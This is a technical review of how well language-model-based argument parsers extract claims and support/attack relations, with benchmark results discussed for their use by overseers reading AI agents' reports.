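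The essay score slightly exceeds 0.886, the level at which human annotators agreed with one another. Elguendouze and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is better than people, because it learned to imitate one fixed set of annotations. The main scoring method also left out words it could not line up with the original because the model had miscopied some of the text. When the researchers realigned the text and scored those words too, the result fell to 0.845, below the human figure.

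### A parser built from prompts

Pirozelli and colleagues took a different approach and fine-tuned nothing. Their system sends a series of prompts to a general-purpose model, and they ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The full version works as follows:

1. The model lists the components and leaves out text that plays no part in the argument.
2. It merges components that repeat or continue the same point, then rewrites each one so that it stands alone.
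3. It picks out the main conclusion.
4. It identifies the components that support or attack the conclusion, then asks the same question about each of those, and so on outwards. Each component can enter the graph only once, which prevents loops.
5. It looks for a place for any component still unattached.
6. It works out which premises only give a reason when taken together, adds implicit premises, and marks attacks that target an inference.

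An undercut is an attack on an inference. Someone might argue that the lawn is wet, so it rained. Someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet and doesn't deny that it rained, but disputes that the wet lawn shows it rained. In a graph whose edges run only between components, an attack can't point to the link itself, so the system inserts an extra node into the link and points the attack at that node.

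The researchers first tested the system on 42 short arguments, averaging about 330 characters, from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini, using Sacrini's own diagrams as the gold annotation. One annotator matched the system's components to Sacrini's, ignoring small differences in wording. Precision was 80.3, recall 72.9 and F1 75.7. The system found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases. It failed when the conclusion was implicit or when it had merged the conclusion with a premise. It also got 80.6% of the links right, but that figure excludes the arguments where extraction went worst, those in which the system's output and Sacrini's diagram had fewer than two components in common.

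Although recall was 73%, two other evaluators gave the graphs an average of 2.96 out of 3 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness to the text. Pirozelli and colleagues attribute the low span scores largely to merging. The system often combined two sentences that Sacrini had kept apart, so components could go unmatched even though the graph contained their content.

The ratings are encouraging, but the sample is small and the arguments are far shorter than a typical agent's report. The researchers also saw considerable variation between runs on the same text, so an overseer who ran this parser twice on one report could get different graphs and possibly different verdicts.

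### How much is lost and how much is merely misaligned

The system did much worse on the standard benchmarks. For these tests, the researchers switched off most of the optional steps, including merging and rewriting, and counted only exact matches. They also tested the system with the gold components supplied, so that it only had to connect them. Link F1 measures whether it connected the right pairs, regardless of whether the relation was support or attack. The last column gives the results of an earlier fine-tuned parser by Morio and colleagues, which found its own components.

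| Text | Span F1 | Link F1, own components | Link F1, gold components | Link F1, Morio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 59.65 | 20.82 | 51.51 | 39.74 |
| Student essays | 33.03 | 0.41 | 22.88 | 55.72 |

The essays' link score of 0.41 out of 100 is so low partly because a link counts only if the components at both ends match exactly. If about 60% of components match, as in the abstracts, both ends will match about 36% of the time. That alone would cut a link score of 51.51 to around 18, close to the 20.82 in the table. For the essays, the same rough calculation cuts 22.88 to 2.5, still well above 0.41.

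In an appendix, Pirozelli and colleagues rescore the components, this time accepting imperfect matches based on how many characters overlap, which helps to separate misplaced boundaries from lost content. When a similarity of 60% is enough, the F1 for components rises to about 82 on the essays and 68 on the abstracts.

The exact-match rule therefore explains most of the shortfall on the essays but little of it on the abstracts. Relaxing the rule recovers about 49 points on the essays, leaving 18 unexplained, but only about 8 on the abstracts, leaving 32. These figures are approximate, partly because the appendix averages its scores differently. The appendix also shows the essay score falling almost to zero when an exact match is required, which conflicts with the 33.03 in the main results. If the lower number is right, exact matching explains even more of the shortfall on the essays, and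 the link score of 0.41 is less surprising.

Some of the remaining points do not represent lost content. If the parser merges two components of equal length, the result may overlap too little with either to count as a match, even though every word is in the graph. Measuring overlap can also match claims that have opposite meanings. "The patch does not expose passwords" and "The patch does expose passwords" share nearly 90% of their characters.

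Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding components is the main bottleneck and that their system understands the arguments well enough. The results on the abstracts fit that conclusion better than those on the essays. Even with gold components, the system scored 22.88 on the essays, less than half of what Morio and colleagues' parser scored without them. On the abstracts, the system scored 51.51 and the parser 39.74, but the system was given the gold components and the parser had to find them.

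### What happens when fact-checkers split text

Many fact-checking systems also break a text into small claims, then check each one against a source. They don't need to identify which claims support which, but their splitting step can go wrong in the same ways.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used several methods to split biographies of 500 people, written by twelve language models, into claims, and calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Depending on the method, the same biographies produced an average of 20 to 43 claims each, and the average share supported ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

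One poor method accounts for most of that spread. Without it, the scores run only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The method worked from a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and it turned a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences failed to support 14% of its claims, compared with 2% to 6% for the other methods. It also ranked ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4, whereas all the other methods put GPT-4 first, so using its scores in training would reward the wrong model's writing.

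Invented claims are easier to fix than omitted ones. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This filter can't restore claims that the splitter left out, and every method they examined left some out. If an omitted claim is false, nobody checks it and the text gets a higher score than it should.

More recent results are better. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. Of these claims, 409 were faithful to the response and 397 made sense on their own. The model missed only three claims. The responses were biographies and answers to questions about science and geography. Most sentences in such text state facts directly, which makes them easier to divide into claims than an argument with concessions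 and unstated premises.

Even a faithful splitter has to decide how much context each claim should keep. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it loses the conditions that make it accurate. If it is kept whole, a checker has to reject all of it even when only the year is wrong. *TriQua* therefore stores a short core statement and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so that a checker can reject one without rejecting the rest. Argument graphs need to preserve qualifiers too, because "All tests pass except the login tests" supports the patch much less than "all tests pass" does.

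Liu and colleagues compared their new method with one that extracts three-part statements and another that keeps full sentences. From 200 long answers about varied and often abstract topics, the three-part method extracted 5,198 facts, the sentence method 10,686 and the new method 10,032. Two language models judged that 91% to 93% of the three-part statements followed from the text, compared with about 98% of the facts from the new method. The full sentences were the easiest to understand alone, but they sometimes included information that the source didn't contain.

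Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes an error analysis which found that when a statement with several parts was not split, the checking model tended to accept the whole statement even if the evidence supported only some of the parts.

However, splitting did not improve accuracy on short claims. Liu and colleagues gave a model claims together with the relevant evidence, so it didn't need to search. In one setup, it scored 87.59 when it judged each claim whole and 83.46 when it first split the claim with their method. In another, judging the claim whole scored 0.3 points higher. The split version more often rejected claims that the evidence supported, because it rejected the whole claim if a single part was refuted. Many of the 50 errors the researchers examined from the first setup came from wrong or ambiguous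 labels in the test set, and many others came from their method being too strict about details.

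## Extracting support and attack relations

After identifying the components, a parser determines how they connect, usually by labeling one pair at a time.

### One label for each ordered pair

Baba and Chudziak (2026) define the task formally in *From Argument Components to Graphs*. A classifier receives a source component, a target component and some surrounding text, such as the paragraph they come from, and labels the pair as support, attack or none. The patch report has three components and so six ordered pairs. The correct labels are support from S to C, attack from A to C, and none for the other four.

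Most pairs of components have no relation, and the share of unrelated pairs grows with the length of the text. If the graph is a tree, every component except the main claim has exactly one outgoing edge. A text with n components then has n − 1 edges among n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so only one pair in n has an edge. A text with 30 components has 29 edges and 841 pairs with no relation.

The three labels combine two decisions. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks for language models, separates them into relation detection (whether two components are linked) and relation identification (what type of link it is). A classifier can be good at one and poor at the other, so readers need to know which one a score measures.

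### Four kinds of wrong edge

A parser can miss a link, invent one, give a real link the wrong sign, or reverse its direction. The table shows each error in the patch example and how it counts when researchers score the three labels pair by pair.

| Error | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed link | No edge from A to C | One attack missed |
| Invented link | A attacks S, as if the log file cast doubt on the test results | One false attack |
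| Wrong sign | A supports C | One attack missed, one false support |
| Wrong direction | C supports S, as if the patch's safety were evidence that the tests pass | One support missed, one false support |

An overall F1 score doesn't show which of these errors a parser makes. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, counted most of them separately. They asked open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters to produce whole argument graphs from three sets of conversations: a BBC political debate programme, Reddit comments on the 2016 US presidential debates, and a collaborative mystery game. These are the counts for one of the best set-ups, Qwen2.5-14B with five worked examples.

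| Conversations | Gold relations | Missed links | Invented links | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC debates | 1,012 | 763 | 204 | 18 |
| Reddit comments | 1,256 | 1,037 | 250 | 26 |
| Mystery game | 462 | 420 | 44 | 7 |

Missed links are by far the largest group of errors. The models mostly linked immediate neighbours and often failed to connect statements that were far apart. The prompt may also explain part of their caution, because it told them not to draw an edge if they were unsure and to look for explicit signals such as "because" or "however". The password sentence in the patch report has no such signal. Many other edges could not be scored because a component at one end had no match in the gold annotation.

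The study does not count reversed edges because its rules require every edge to run from a later statement to an earlier one. This works for conversations, where people reply to what came before, but would not work for a report that presents its evidence first and ends with "so the patch is safe to deploy".

When the models connected the right pair, they nearly always recognised support and usually recognised attack. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* shows a similar pattern with gold components. Its link F1 fell by only about 5 points on the medical abstracts and 0.2 on the student essays when the relation type also had to be correct. But these scores mostly reflect support relations. The macro F1 on the abstracts was only 23.45, so the rarer types did much worse than support.

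Language models could already tell support from attack fairly well in 2024. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024), in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, showed open models four solved examples and asked them to label one relation at a time as support or attack. Across ten datasets, the best model, a compressed version of Llama 2 70B, reached a macro F1 of 75, compared with 68 for the best fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. On the student essays, Llama scored 94 on support but only 52 on attack.

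Every pair in that test had a link, so the models didn't have to decide whether one existed. Gorur and colleagues acknowledge that most real applications also need a "no relation" label, and they left that harder task to future work.

### Objections to an inference

Some objections don't fit any of the three labels. Suppose a reviewer answers the patch report with "The tests never run the logging code" (U). The reviewer is objecting that passing these tests is a poor reason to think the patch is safe. The reviewer accepts that all tests pass and doesn't say that the patch is unsafe. This is an undercut, like the sprinkler in the wet-lawn example. A rebuttal would deny a statement directly, for example by saying that two tests failed.

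A three-label classifier can only classify U's relation to S and its relation to C. The next table shows the DF-QuAD results for each classification, excluding the log file. The base scores are 0.5 for C, 0.6 for S and 0.8 for U.

| What the parser draws | Final strength of S | Final strength of C |
|---|---|---|
| No edge from U | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| U attacks S | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| U attacks C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
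| U attacks the link from S to C | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the last row, U attacks an extra node in the middle of the link. That node has a base score of 0, so it passes on the strength of S when nothing attacks it. The attack is strong enough to block S completely, so C goes back to 0.5, the score it would have if nobody had mentioned the tests.

None of the three-label graphs gives this result. Without an edge, the objection has no effect. If U attacks C, the objection counts as evidence that the patch is unsafe, which the reviewer never claimed, and C falls below the threshold of 0.5. If U attacks S, C gets a more reasonable strength, but "all tests pass" loses nearly all of its strength even though it is true. If S also supported a claim that the login page still works, that claim would lose support for no good reason.

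Classification is easier without a separate label for undercuts. Cakar and Kristensson chose a semantics that doesn't distinguish between kinds of attack, partly because ASPIC+, a richer formalism, would have required six labels or more than one model. The prompt in the study of online conversations listed undercutting as one form of attack, so the resulting graphs don't show which attacks were undercuts.

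*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* looks for undercuts. For each attack, the system prompts a language model with the inferences that involve the attacked component to determine whether the attack targets one of them. Two evaluators gave its handling of undercuts an average of 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the 42 textbook arguments contained any. That is very little evidence about how well the system would handle reviews of AI-written code, where undercuts such as "the tests don't cover that" are probably common.

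### Rare attacks in student essays

Baba and Chudziak tested several ways of labelling pairs of components in the student essays. They supplied the gold components, marked the source and target within the full paragraph, and paired only components from the same paragraph, since most relations in these essays are local. The 80 test essays produced 2,407 pairs. About two thirds had no relation, and 42 (1.7%) were attacks.

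The study compared prompted models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, two fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, and a system in which models debate the label. The last three columns give the F1 score for each label.

| Method | Macro F1 | Support | Attack | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct prompt | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.340 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.327 | 0.716 |
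| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with detailed definitions | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Debate about every pair | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.378 | 0.697 |
| Debate about uncertain pairs only | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.427 | 0.698 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.071 | 0.797 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.522 | 0.610 | 0.167 | 0.788 |

Every method did worst on attacks. An F1 of about 0.43 could mean that a system finds 18 of the 42 attacks and reports 24 that don't exist. Attacks are also the only edges that can directly count against a claim, so a parser with this score would be a weak basis for a safety review.

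The RoBERTa models did especially badly on attacks because they had only 160 examples to learn from. Baba and Chudziak suggest that the Gemini models did better because they had already learned a general concept of contradiction. The RoBERTa models were better at recognising pairs with no relation, so which kind of model scores higher depends on how the classes are averaged. When each class is weighted by its size, RoBERTa-large scores 0.721 and the best Gemini method scores 0.684.

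### Debating only the uncertain pairs

The debate system works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimates the probability of each label.
2. If the highest probability is above a set threshold, the system accepts that label and skips the debate. Baba and Chudziak call this confidence gating.
3. Otherwise, two debaters argue for the two most likely labels, with two turns each. One of them may have to argue that there is no relation.
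4. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the debate and chooses a label. Its instructions are to penalise logical leaps that the text doesn't support, and to choose "none" if neither side makes a good enough case.

The aim is to catch links that sound plausible but aren't in the text. The results depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Pairs debated | Macro F1 | Attack F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | 0.562 | 0.383 |
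| 0.60 | 286 | 0.583 | 0.425 |
| 0.70 | 332 | 0.585 | 0.427 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 | 0.571 | 0.374 |
| Debate every pair | 2,407 | 0.561 | 0.378 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.70, debate corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 36. Debating every pair took much more computation but reduced the net gain to 13, with 249 labels corrected and 236 made wrong. The first model was usually right when it was confident. Debating those pairs let one side build a plausible case for an unlikely label, which the judge sometimes accepted.

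Even the gain from selective debate is doubtful. It beat a single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.007 in macro F1, and Baba and Chudziak did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. On attacks the lead was 0.015, but the test set had only 42 attacks, so one or two more correct answers from the single prompt would close it. Baba and Chudziak also chose the 0.70 threshold by comparing results on the same test pairs, which favours the debate system. The sharp drop between 0.70 and 0.75 suggests that a threshold chosen on one set of documents might not work on another.

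These scores would probably be lower in a complete parser, which has to find its own components. An AI system might make a claim in the summary of its report and mention the problem with it several pages later, under "known issues". A parser that compares only components in the same paragraph would never compare those two.

### Higher scores on short texts

Cakar and Kristensson report much better results with GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Argumentative Microtexts, a collection of roughly 290 short texts. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.81, with a precision of 0.759 and a recall of 0.837 on attacks. The test set contained 49 attacks, so the model found 41 and predicted 13 that weren't in the gold annotation.

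| | Student essays | Short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | Gemini 2.5 with selective debate | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
| Test pairs | 2,407 | 434 |
| Share of attacks | 1.7% | 11% |
| Share with no relation | About two thirds | Half |
| Macro F1 | 0.585 | 0.810 |
| Attack F1 | 0.427 | 0.796 |

Both tests supplied the gold components, so errors in finding components don't explain the difference. Fine-tuning explains part of it. When Cakar and Kristensson gave GPT-4.1 five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, it scored 0.71, which is ten points lower but still well above the best result on the essays.

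The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the texts and the mix of pairs, though the tests also used different models. A short text has fewer components that could plausibly be related and less context to track. Cakar and Kristensson also used only a sample of the unrelated pairs, so attacks were more than six times as common as in the essay test. When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false attacks than real ones. A parser working on a full report has to classify all the unrelated pairs, so the essay test is closer to real use in this respect.

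Fine-tuning on a similar scale has also worked on other texts. Cakar and Kristensson cite work by Cabessa and colleagues in which a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 0.747 on a comparable task using the medical abstracts. The poor results for fine-tuned RoBERTa on the essays therefore show only that a small model with 160 examples of attacks didn't learn to recognise them, not that fine-tuning is a bad approach to relations.

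Cakar and Kristensson's risk-assessment pipeline labels relations with ModernBERT-large, a model with about half a billion parameters, because the number of pairs would make the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 too expensive. ModernBERT-large scored almost as well overall, at 0.79, but it makes different errors. When it labels a pair as an attack, it is right 89% of the time, but it finds only 70% of the attacks. This makes it more plausible that it missed some attacks in the risk report, where it found only one for every twelve supports.

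More training data might help if it is the right kind. Cakar and Kristensson added artificially generated examples and found that the models learned the generator's quirks instead of the patterns of argument. They suggest training on a wider range of real data and giving the classifier the text around each pair.

### Judging a sentence against a topic

The highest published scores come from an easier task than extracting relations between arguments. Bhargava and colleagues, who reviewed 164 studies, warn that argument mining systems are difficult to compare directly because they define their tasks differently. For example, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (March 2026) tests ten models, up to GPT-5.2, on whether a sentence is for or against a topic, such as nuclear energy. The target is always the topic, so a model can't choose the wrong target or reverse the direction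 of the relation.

The researchers used two collections. The UKP corpus contains over 25,000 sentences from online texts about eight controversial topics, labelled as for, against or no argument. The Args.me corpus comes from debate websites, and its arguments are all either for or against. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy across four differently worded prompts, at 78.0% on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me. The lower score on UKP fits the evidence that deciding whether a relation exists is harder than deciding whether it is support or attack, though the collections also differ in other ways.

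Taking a majority vote across the four prompts raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 80.4% and 92.4%. On UKP, the open model gpt-oss-120b gained even more from voting and finished slightly ahead, at 82.1%. A parser could use the same method, but it would have to query the model four times for every pair.

The most common error on UKP was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument, and whether models labelled it "for" or "against" depended on the topic. For the death penalty, 43.2% of the errors made by the three strongest models were neutral sentences labelled "against". For marijuana legalisation, the most common error was to label neutral sentences "for". The researchers suspect that the models rely partly on the expected stance in a debate. If parsers do something similar, they might label any mention of passwords in a security report as an objection, even in a sentence that only describes what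 a scan looked for.

Other errors came from how people phrase arguments:

- Sentences with words such as "but" or "although" accounted for around 6,900 errors. The models sometimes followed the concession at the start and missed the point that came after it.
- In about 2,000 cases, models treated a fact or statistic as neutral information when the writer was using it as evidence. GPT-5.2 rarely did this.
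- In about 430 cases, models reversed the stance completely, often because a sentence began with a word such as "it" or "that" and they misjudged what the word referred to.

These are error counts, not error rates, so common constructions tend to rank high. They still point to likely problems in AI-written reports. For example, the first half of "The scan found one exposed file, but it contains only test data" reads as an attack on the patch, although the full sentence defends it. Rewriting components to stand alone should help with the pronouns, but a parser also has to keep both halves of a concession together or connect them correctly.

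Some of the apparent errors were reasonable answers. An annotator rechecked 442 sentences about abortion where GPT-5.2's answers differed from the original labels. The annotator sided with the model on 87 and still counted the other 355 as errors.

### The newest published scores

The newest model with published relation scores is GPT-5.4. *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) tested it on official brochures for 53 Swiss federal votes, which set out the arguments for and against each proposal. Nobody appears to have published scores for a model released since mid-2026, and newer models may well do better than those described here.

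GPT-5.4 received each text divided into segments, together with the main claim. For each segment that was part of the argument, it had to identify which claim the segment was about and whether the segment supported or attacked that claim. Without any worked examples, it got both answers right 43% of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.32. SwissBERT, a language model for Switzerland's national languages that the researchers fine-tuned on the brochures, got both right 49% of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.48. Each model's scores cover only segments it had correctly labelled as a claim or a premise, so the two models were not tested on exactly the same segments.

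Most of the mistakes probably came from linking a premise to the wrong claim. Each section of a brochure argues for only one side, so its premises almost always support one of the claims in that section, and the difficulty is choosing which one. Conrad and colleagues conclude that choosing correctly requires a better understanding of the document's structure than GPT-5.4 showed in this test.

The brochures also have the same content in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and the researchers aligned them segment by segment. GPT-5.4 got 34% of relations right in French and 49% in Romansh, a language with about 38,000 speakers. Some of this difference may come from which segments were counted in each language, but the results suggest that a parser can produce different graphs for the same argument depending on its wording.

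## What the benchmark scores do and do not measure

Published scores measure how closely a parser matched one set of human labels, usually on text that people wrote. They do not measure how accurate the parser would be on a report that an AI system has just written, which is what an overseer needs to know. A parser can score well on the benchmark and do badly on the report, and some of the disagreements with the labels that count as errors may not be mistakes.

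### When the annotators disagree

Cunningham and colleagues tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. Two experts labelled each pair and agreed 76.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted without worked examples, matched the final labels on 74% of the pairs.

The model's 74% and the experts' 76.6% measure different things. The model's score is its agreement with the label the group settled on, while the experts' score is agreement between two people. If the third expert always sided with one of the first two, those two matched the final label on all of the pairs they agreed on and, on average, half of the pairs they disputed, or about 88% overall. That figure is inflated because their own labels helped to decide the final one, and a fair comparison would need another expert who had no part in the labelling. Even so,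 the model is probably somewhat further behind the experts than the two scores suggest.

Percentage agreement also makes the labelling look more consistent than it is, because two people will agree on some pairs by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each label 80% of pairs as support and divide the rest evenly between the other two labels, they would agree on 66% of pairs by chance. An observed agreement of 76.6% would then give a kappa of only 0.31. The kappas in the parliamentary data ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that some topics are harder to label than others.

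One of the researchers' examples shows that two labels can both be reasonable. A provision asked the European Commission and the member states to continue a programme for better regulation. A summary of the debate mentioned a member who criticised the whole report for helping large companies and so risking more inequality. Claude Haiku, which the researchers used to build their graphs, labelled this criticism as an attack on the provision. That makes sense if opposing the report means opposing everything in it. A reader looking for an objection to better regulation in particular would label it "neither".

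The published results don't show how many of Sonnet's errors are second readings of this kind. Sonnet differed from the final label on about 125 pairs, and the first two experts had disagreed on about 113. So at least a dozen or so of Sonnet's errors were on pairs where both experts had given the same answer, and all of them could have been.

A defensible reading can still be a problem for an overseer. Suppose a reviewer says of the patch that "this release was rushed". Some readers would call that an attack on the claim "this patch is safe to deploy", and others a complaint about something else. If the complaint has a base score of 0.7 and the only other reason is "all tests pass", with a base score of 0.6, the claim's final score is 0.45 on the first reading and 0.80 on the second.

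Annotators disagree mostly about how the components of an argument relate to each other. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 226 essays by Chinese high school students annotated for *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education*. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.95 on where components begin and end, but only 0.68 on the relations between them, which were labelled with 14 types instead of two.

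### Models that learn the dataset

A parser may also score well because it has learned patterns specific to one dataset. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested for this on the basic task of deciding whether a sentence is an argument. They reviewed 52 datasets, chose 17 English ones that were large enough and had suitable labels, and took 1,700 sentences from each, half of them arguments. They then trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and three similar models on one dataset at a time, and tested them on all 17.

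The best models averaged a macro F1 of 0.79 when the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the results fell below that average, even counting only the best model for each pair of datasets. In 62% of cases the score was under 0.65, and in 8% it was under 0.5, which is roughly what guessing would give.

The researchers also repeated the tests after removing punctuation and words such as "because", "against" and "therefore", which cut about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". If the models had learned to recognise the structure of an argument, their scores should have fallen sharply. The table gives the best macro F1 of the four models in each condition.

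| Test sentences | Trained on the same dataset | Same dataset, half the words removed | Trained on the other 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| UKP, controversial topics | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| AEC, online debates | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On the first three datasets, the models did nearly as well without the connecting words. They seem to have relied largely on vocabulary, which may be enough to separate the findings from the background in a medical abstract. Vocabulary can be real evidence that a sentence argues for something, but the relevant words change with the subject, so learning how students write about cloning teaches a model little about how a coding model writes about log files.

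The AEC row shows the opposite pattern. AEC's labels depend on five markers, such as "so" and "if", and a model that learns to spot them scores 0.96. Spotting these markers barely helps on other datasets, where no model trained on AEC scored above 0.63.

Part of the drop comes from differences in how the datasets define an argument. Some count only sentences that make a claim, while others also count evidence, so a model that applies one definition correctly can score lower under another. Transfer also worked better between similar texts. BERT trained on one collection of scientific literature scored 0.82 on the medical abstracts.

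Feger and colleagues did not test relations or large language models, but the parliamentary data provides some evidence on both. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on eight existing datasets of argument relations. It labelled 21% of the pairs correctly, worse than choosing among the three labels at random. Larger models did far better without special training, so fine-tuning on standard benchmarks can be worse than no fine-tuning when the text is new.

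A prompt that works with one model can also work badly with another. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 68% to 69%, but lowered Claude Haiku 3.5's from 65% to 55% and Qwen3 30B's from 64% to 45%. The prompt contained one example of support and one of attack but none of an unrelated pair, which may have led the weaker models to label unrelated pairs as related.

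*ArgBench* tests larger models more broadly. Its 46 tasks include 16 on argument mining, which range from labelling a single pair to dividing a whole document into components. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 had the highest mining average of the eleven models tested, at 0.597. Without examples, it averaged 0.536. A parser has to do several of these tasks in sequence, so neither average measures a parser's accuracy.

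One of the hardest tasks was finding the argumentative spans in web discussions. These are the best F1 scores for different kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on these web discussions | Mistral 22B | 0.270 |
| Fine-tuned on the 45 other tasks | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.207 |
| No fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | 0.212 |

The scores count only exact matches, so they exaggerate how much text the models missed. Comparing the rows is more useful. After training on 45 related tasks, the best open model scored about the same as a general-purpose model with no special training. Mistral 22B scored 0.270 when trained on the web discussions alone, but only 0.194 when trained on argument mining tasks first and then on the web discussions.

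### False links in a long report

Even a classifier that keeps its accuracy on new text can produce a very inaccurate graph, because so few of the pairs in a long text are linked. Take the earlier example of a 30-claim tree, with its 29 true links and 841 unlinked pairs, and suppose that a classifier finds 81% of the true links and wrongly links 17.5% of the unlinked pairs. These two rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. The classifier then finds 0.81 × 29 ≈ 23 true links and invents 0.175 × 841 ≈ 147 false ones, so

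precision = 23.5 / (23.5 + 147.2) ≈ 14%.

About six of every seven links in the graph would be false. Yet the same classifier would score well on a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. With 29 of each, it would add only about five false links, and its precision would be 82%. In Cakar and Kristensson's test on short texts, half of the pairs were related.

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer pairs. Suppose the 30 claims fall into six paragraphs of five. In each paragraph, four links connect the other claims to the main point, and five links connect the main points across paragraphs. The table applies the same two rates to different sets of candidate pairs.

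| Pairs the parser compares | Candidate pairs | True links found | False links | Precision | Share of all true links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ordered pair | 870 | 23.5 | 147.2 | 14% | 81% |
| One direction only | 435 | 23.5 | 71.1 | 25% | 81% |
| Same paragraph only | 120 | 19.4 | 16.8 | 54% | 67% |
| Same paragraph, then the six main points | 150 | 23.5 | 21.2 | 53% | 81% |

Each restriction depends on information the parser may not have. Comparing in one direction, a rule Cunningham and colleagues build into their graphs, suits debates but loses links in a report with reasons both before and after its conclusion. Comparing only within paragraphs, as Baba and Chudziak do, loses all five links between paragraphs. The restriction in the last row recovers them only if the parser correctly identifies each paragraph's main point.

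The calculation also assumes that the classifier is equally reliable on every pair. Unrelated pairs should be easier to identify when the two claims are about different subjects, so 147 may be too high for the full set of pairs. Claims in one paragraph usually share a subject, so restricting the candidates probably leaves the harder cases and improves precision by less than the table shows.

The tree in the example links 3.3% of ordered pairs, which is realistic. *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings* (2023) reports about 3% for a collection of public comments on proposed regulations. Ren and colleagues found that comparing only components within 15 places of each other kept almost 99% of the linked pairs in their essays. After they also restricted which component types they compared, 3,923 linked and 20,441 unlinked pairs remained. At the same assumed rates, precision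 on these pairs would be about 47%.

Real parsers may draw too many links when they compare every pair of arguments. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) used a language model to classify all the possible relations in a set of debates. The model labelled 45.6% of them as attacks and 34.7% as supports, and found no relation in about a fifth. With a simpler prompting method, nearly 18% of the attacks were on arguments by the same debater, which is possible but unusual. Debaters address one another's points, so many of the links the model found may be right, but no gold annotation shows how many.

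Parsers can also err in the other direction. When Bhargava and colleagues asked open models to produce a whole graph at once, the models missed most of the links in the conversations. An overseer therefore can't assume which way a new parser will err.

### Text that models write

The corpora behind these scores contain hardly any text like the patch report. The 33 datasets in *ArgBench* come from nine genres, including student essays, court cases, news, encyclopedia articles and online debates. A coding agent's report may be longer than most of these texts, and a claim may appear several pages from its evidence. The survey by Li and colleagues finds that even the best models have trouble with relations that span paragraphs. It also describes how a new genre can require new labels. Annotators of Reddit discussions, for instance, added labels for rebuttal and for softening a point because support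 and attack didn't cover all the ways people responded to each other.

Researchers run parsers on text that models wrote, but they don't measure the parsers' accuracy on it. Cunningham and colleagues built graphs from summaries written by Claude models, but their labelled pairs came from the debates themselves. The human raters in Bricman and colleagues' study judged who won each ChatGPT debate, not which statements supported or attacked others. There seems to be no corpus of agents' reports or AI safety debates with gold labels for support and attack relations.

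The closest match is *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning traces, the long reasoning that some language models write out before an answer. The researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, all on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They divided each trace into steps, gave each step one of eight labels and connected the steps with 14 kinds of edges. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two steps, because the first half is a calculation and the second half is a plan.

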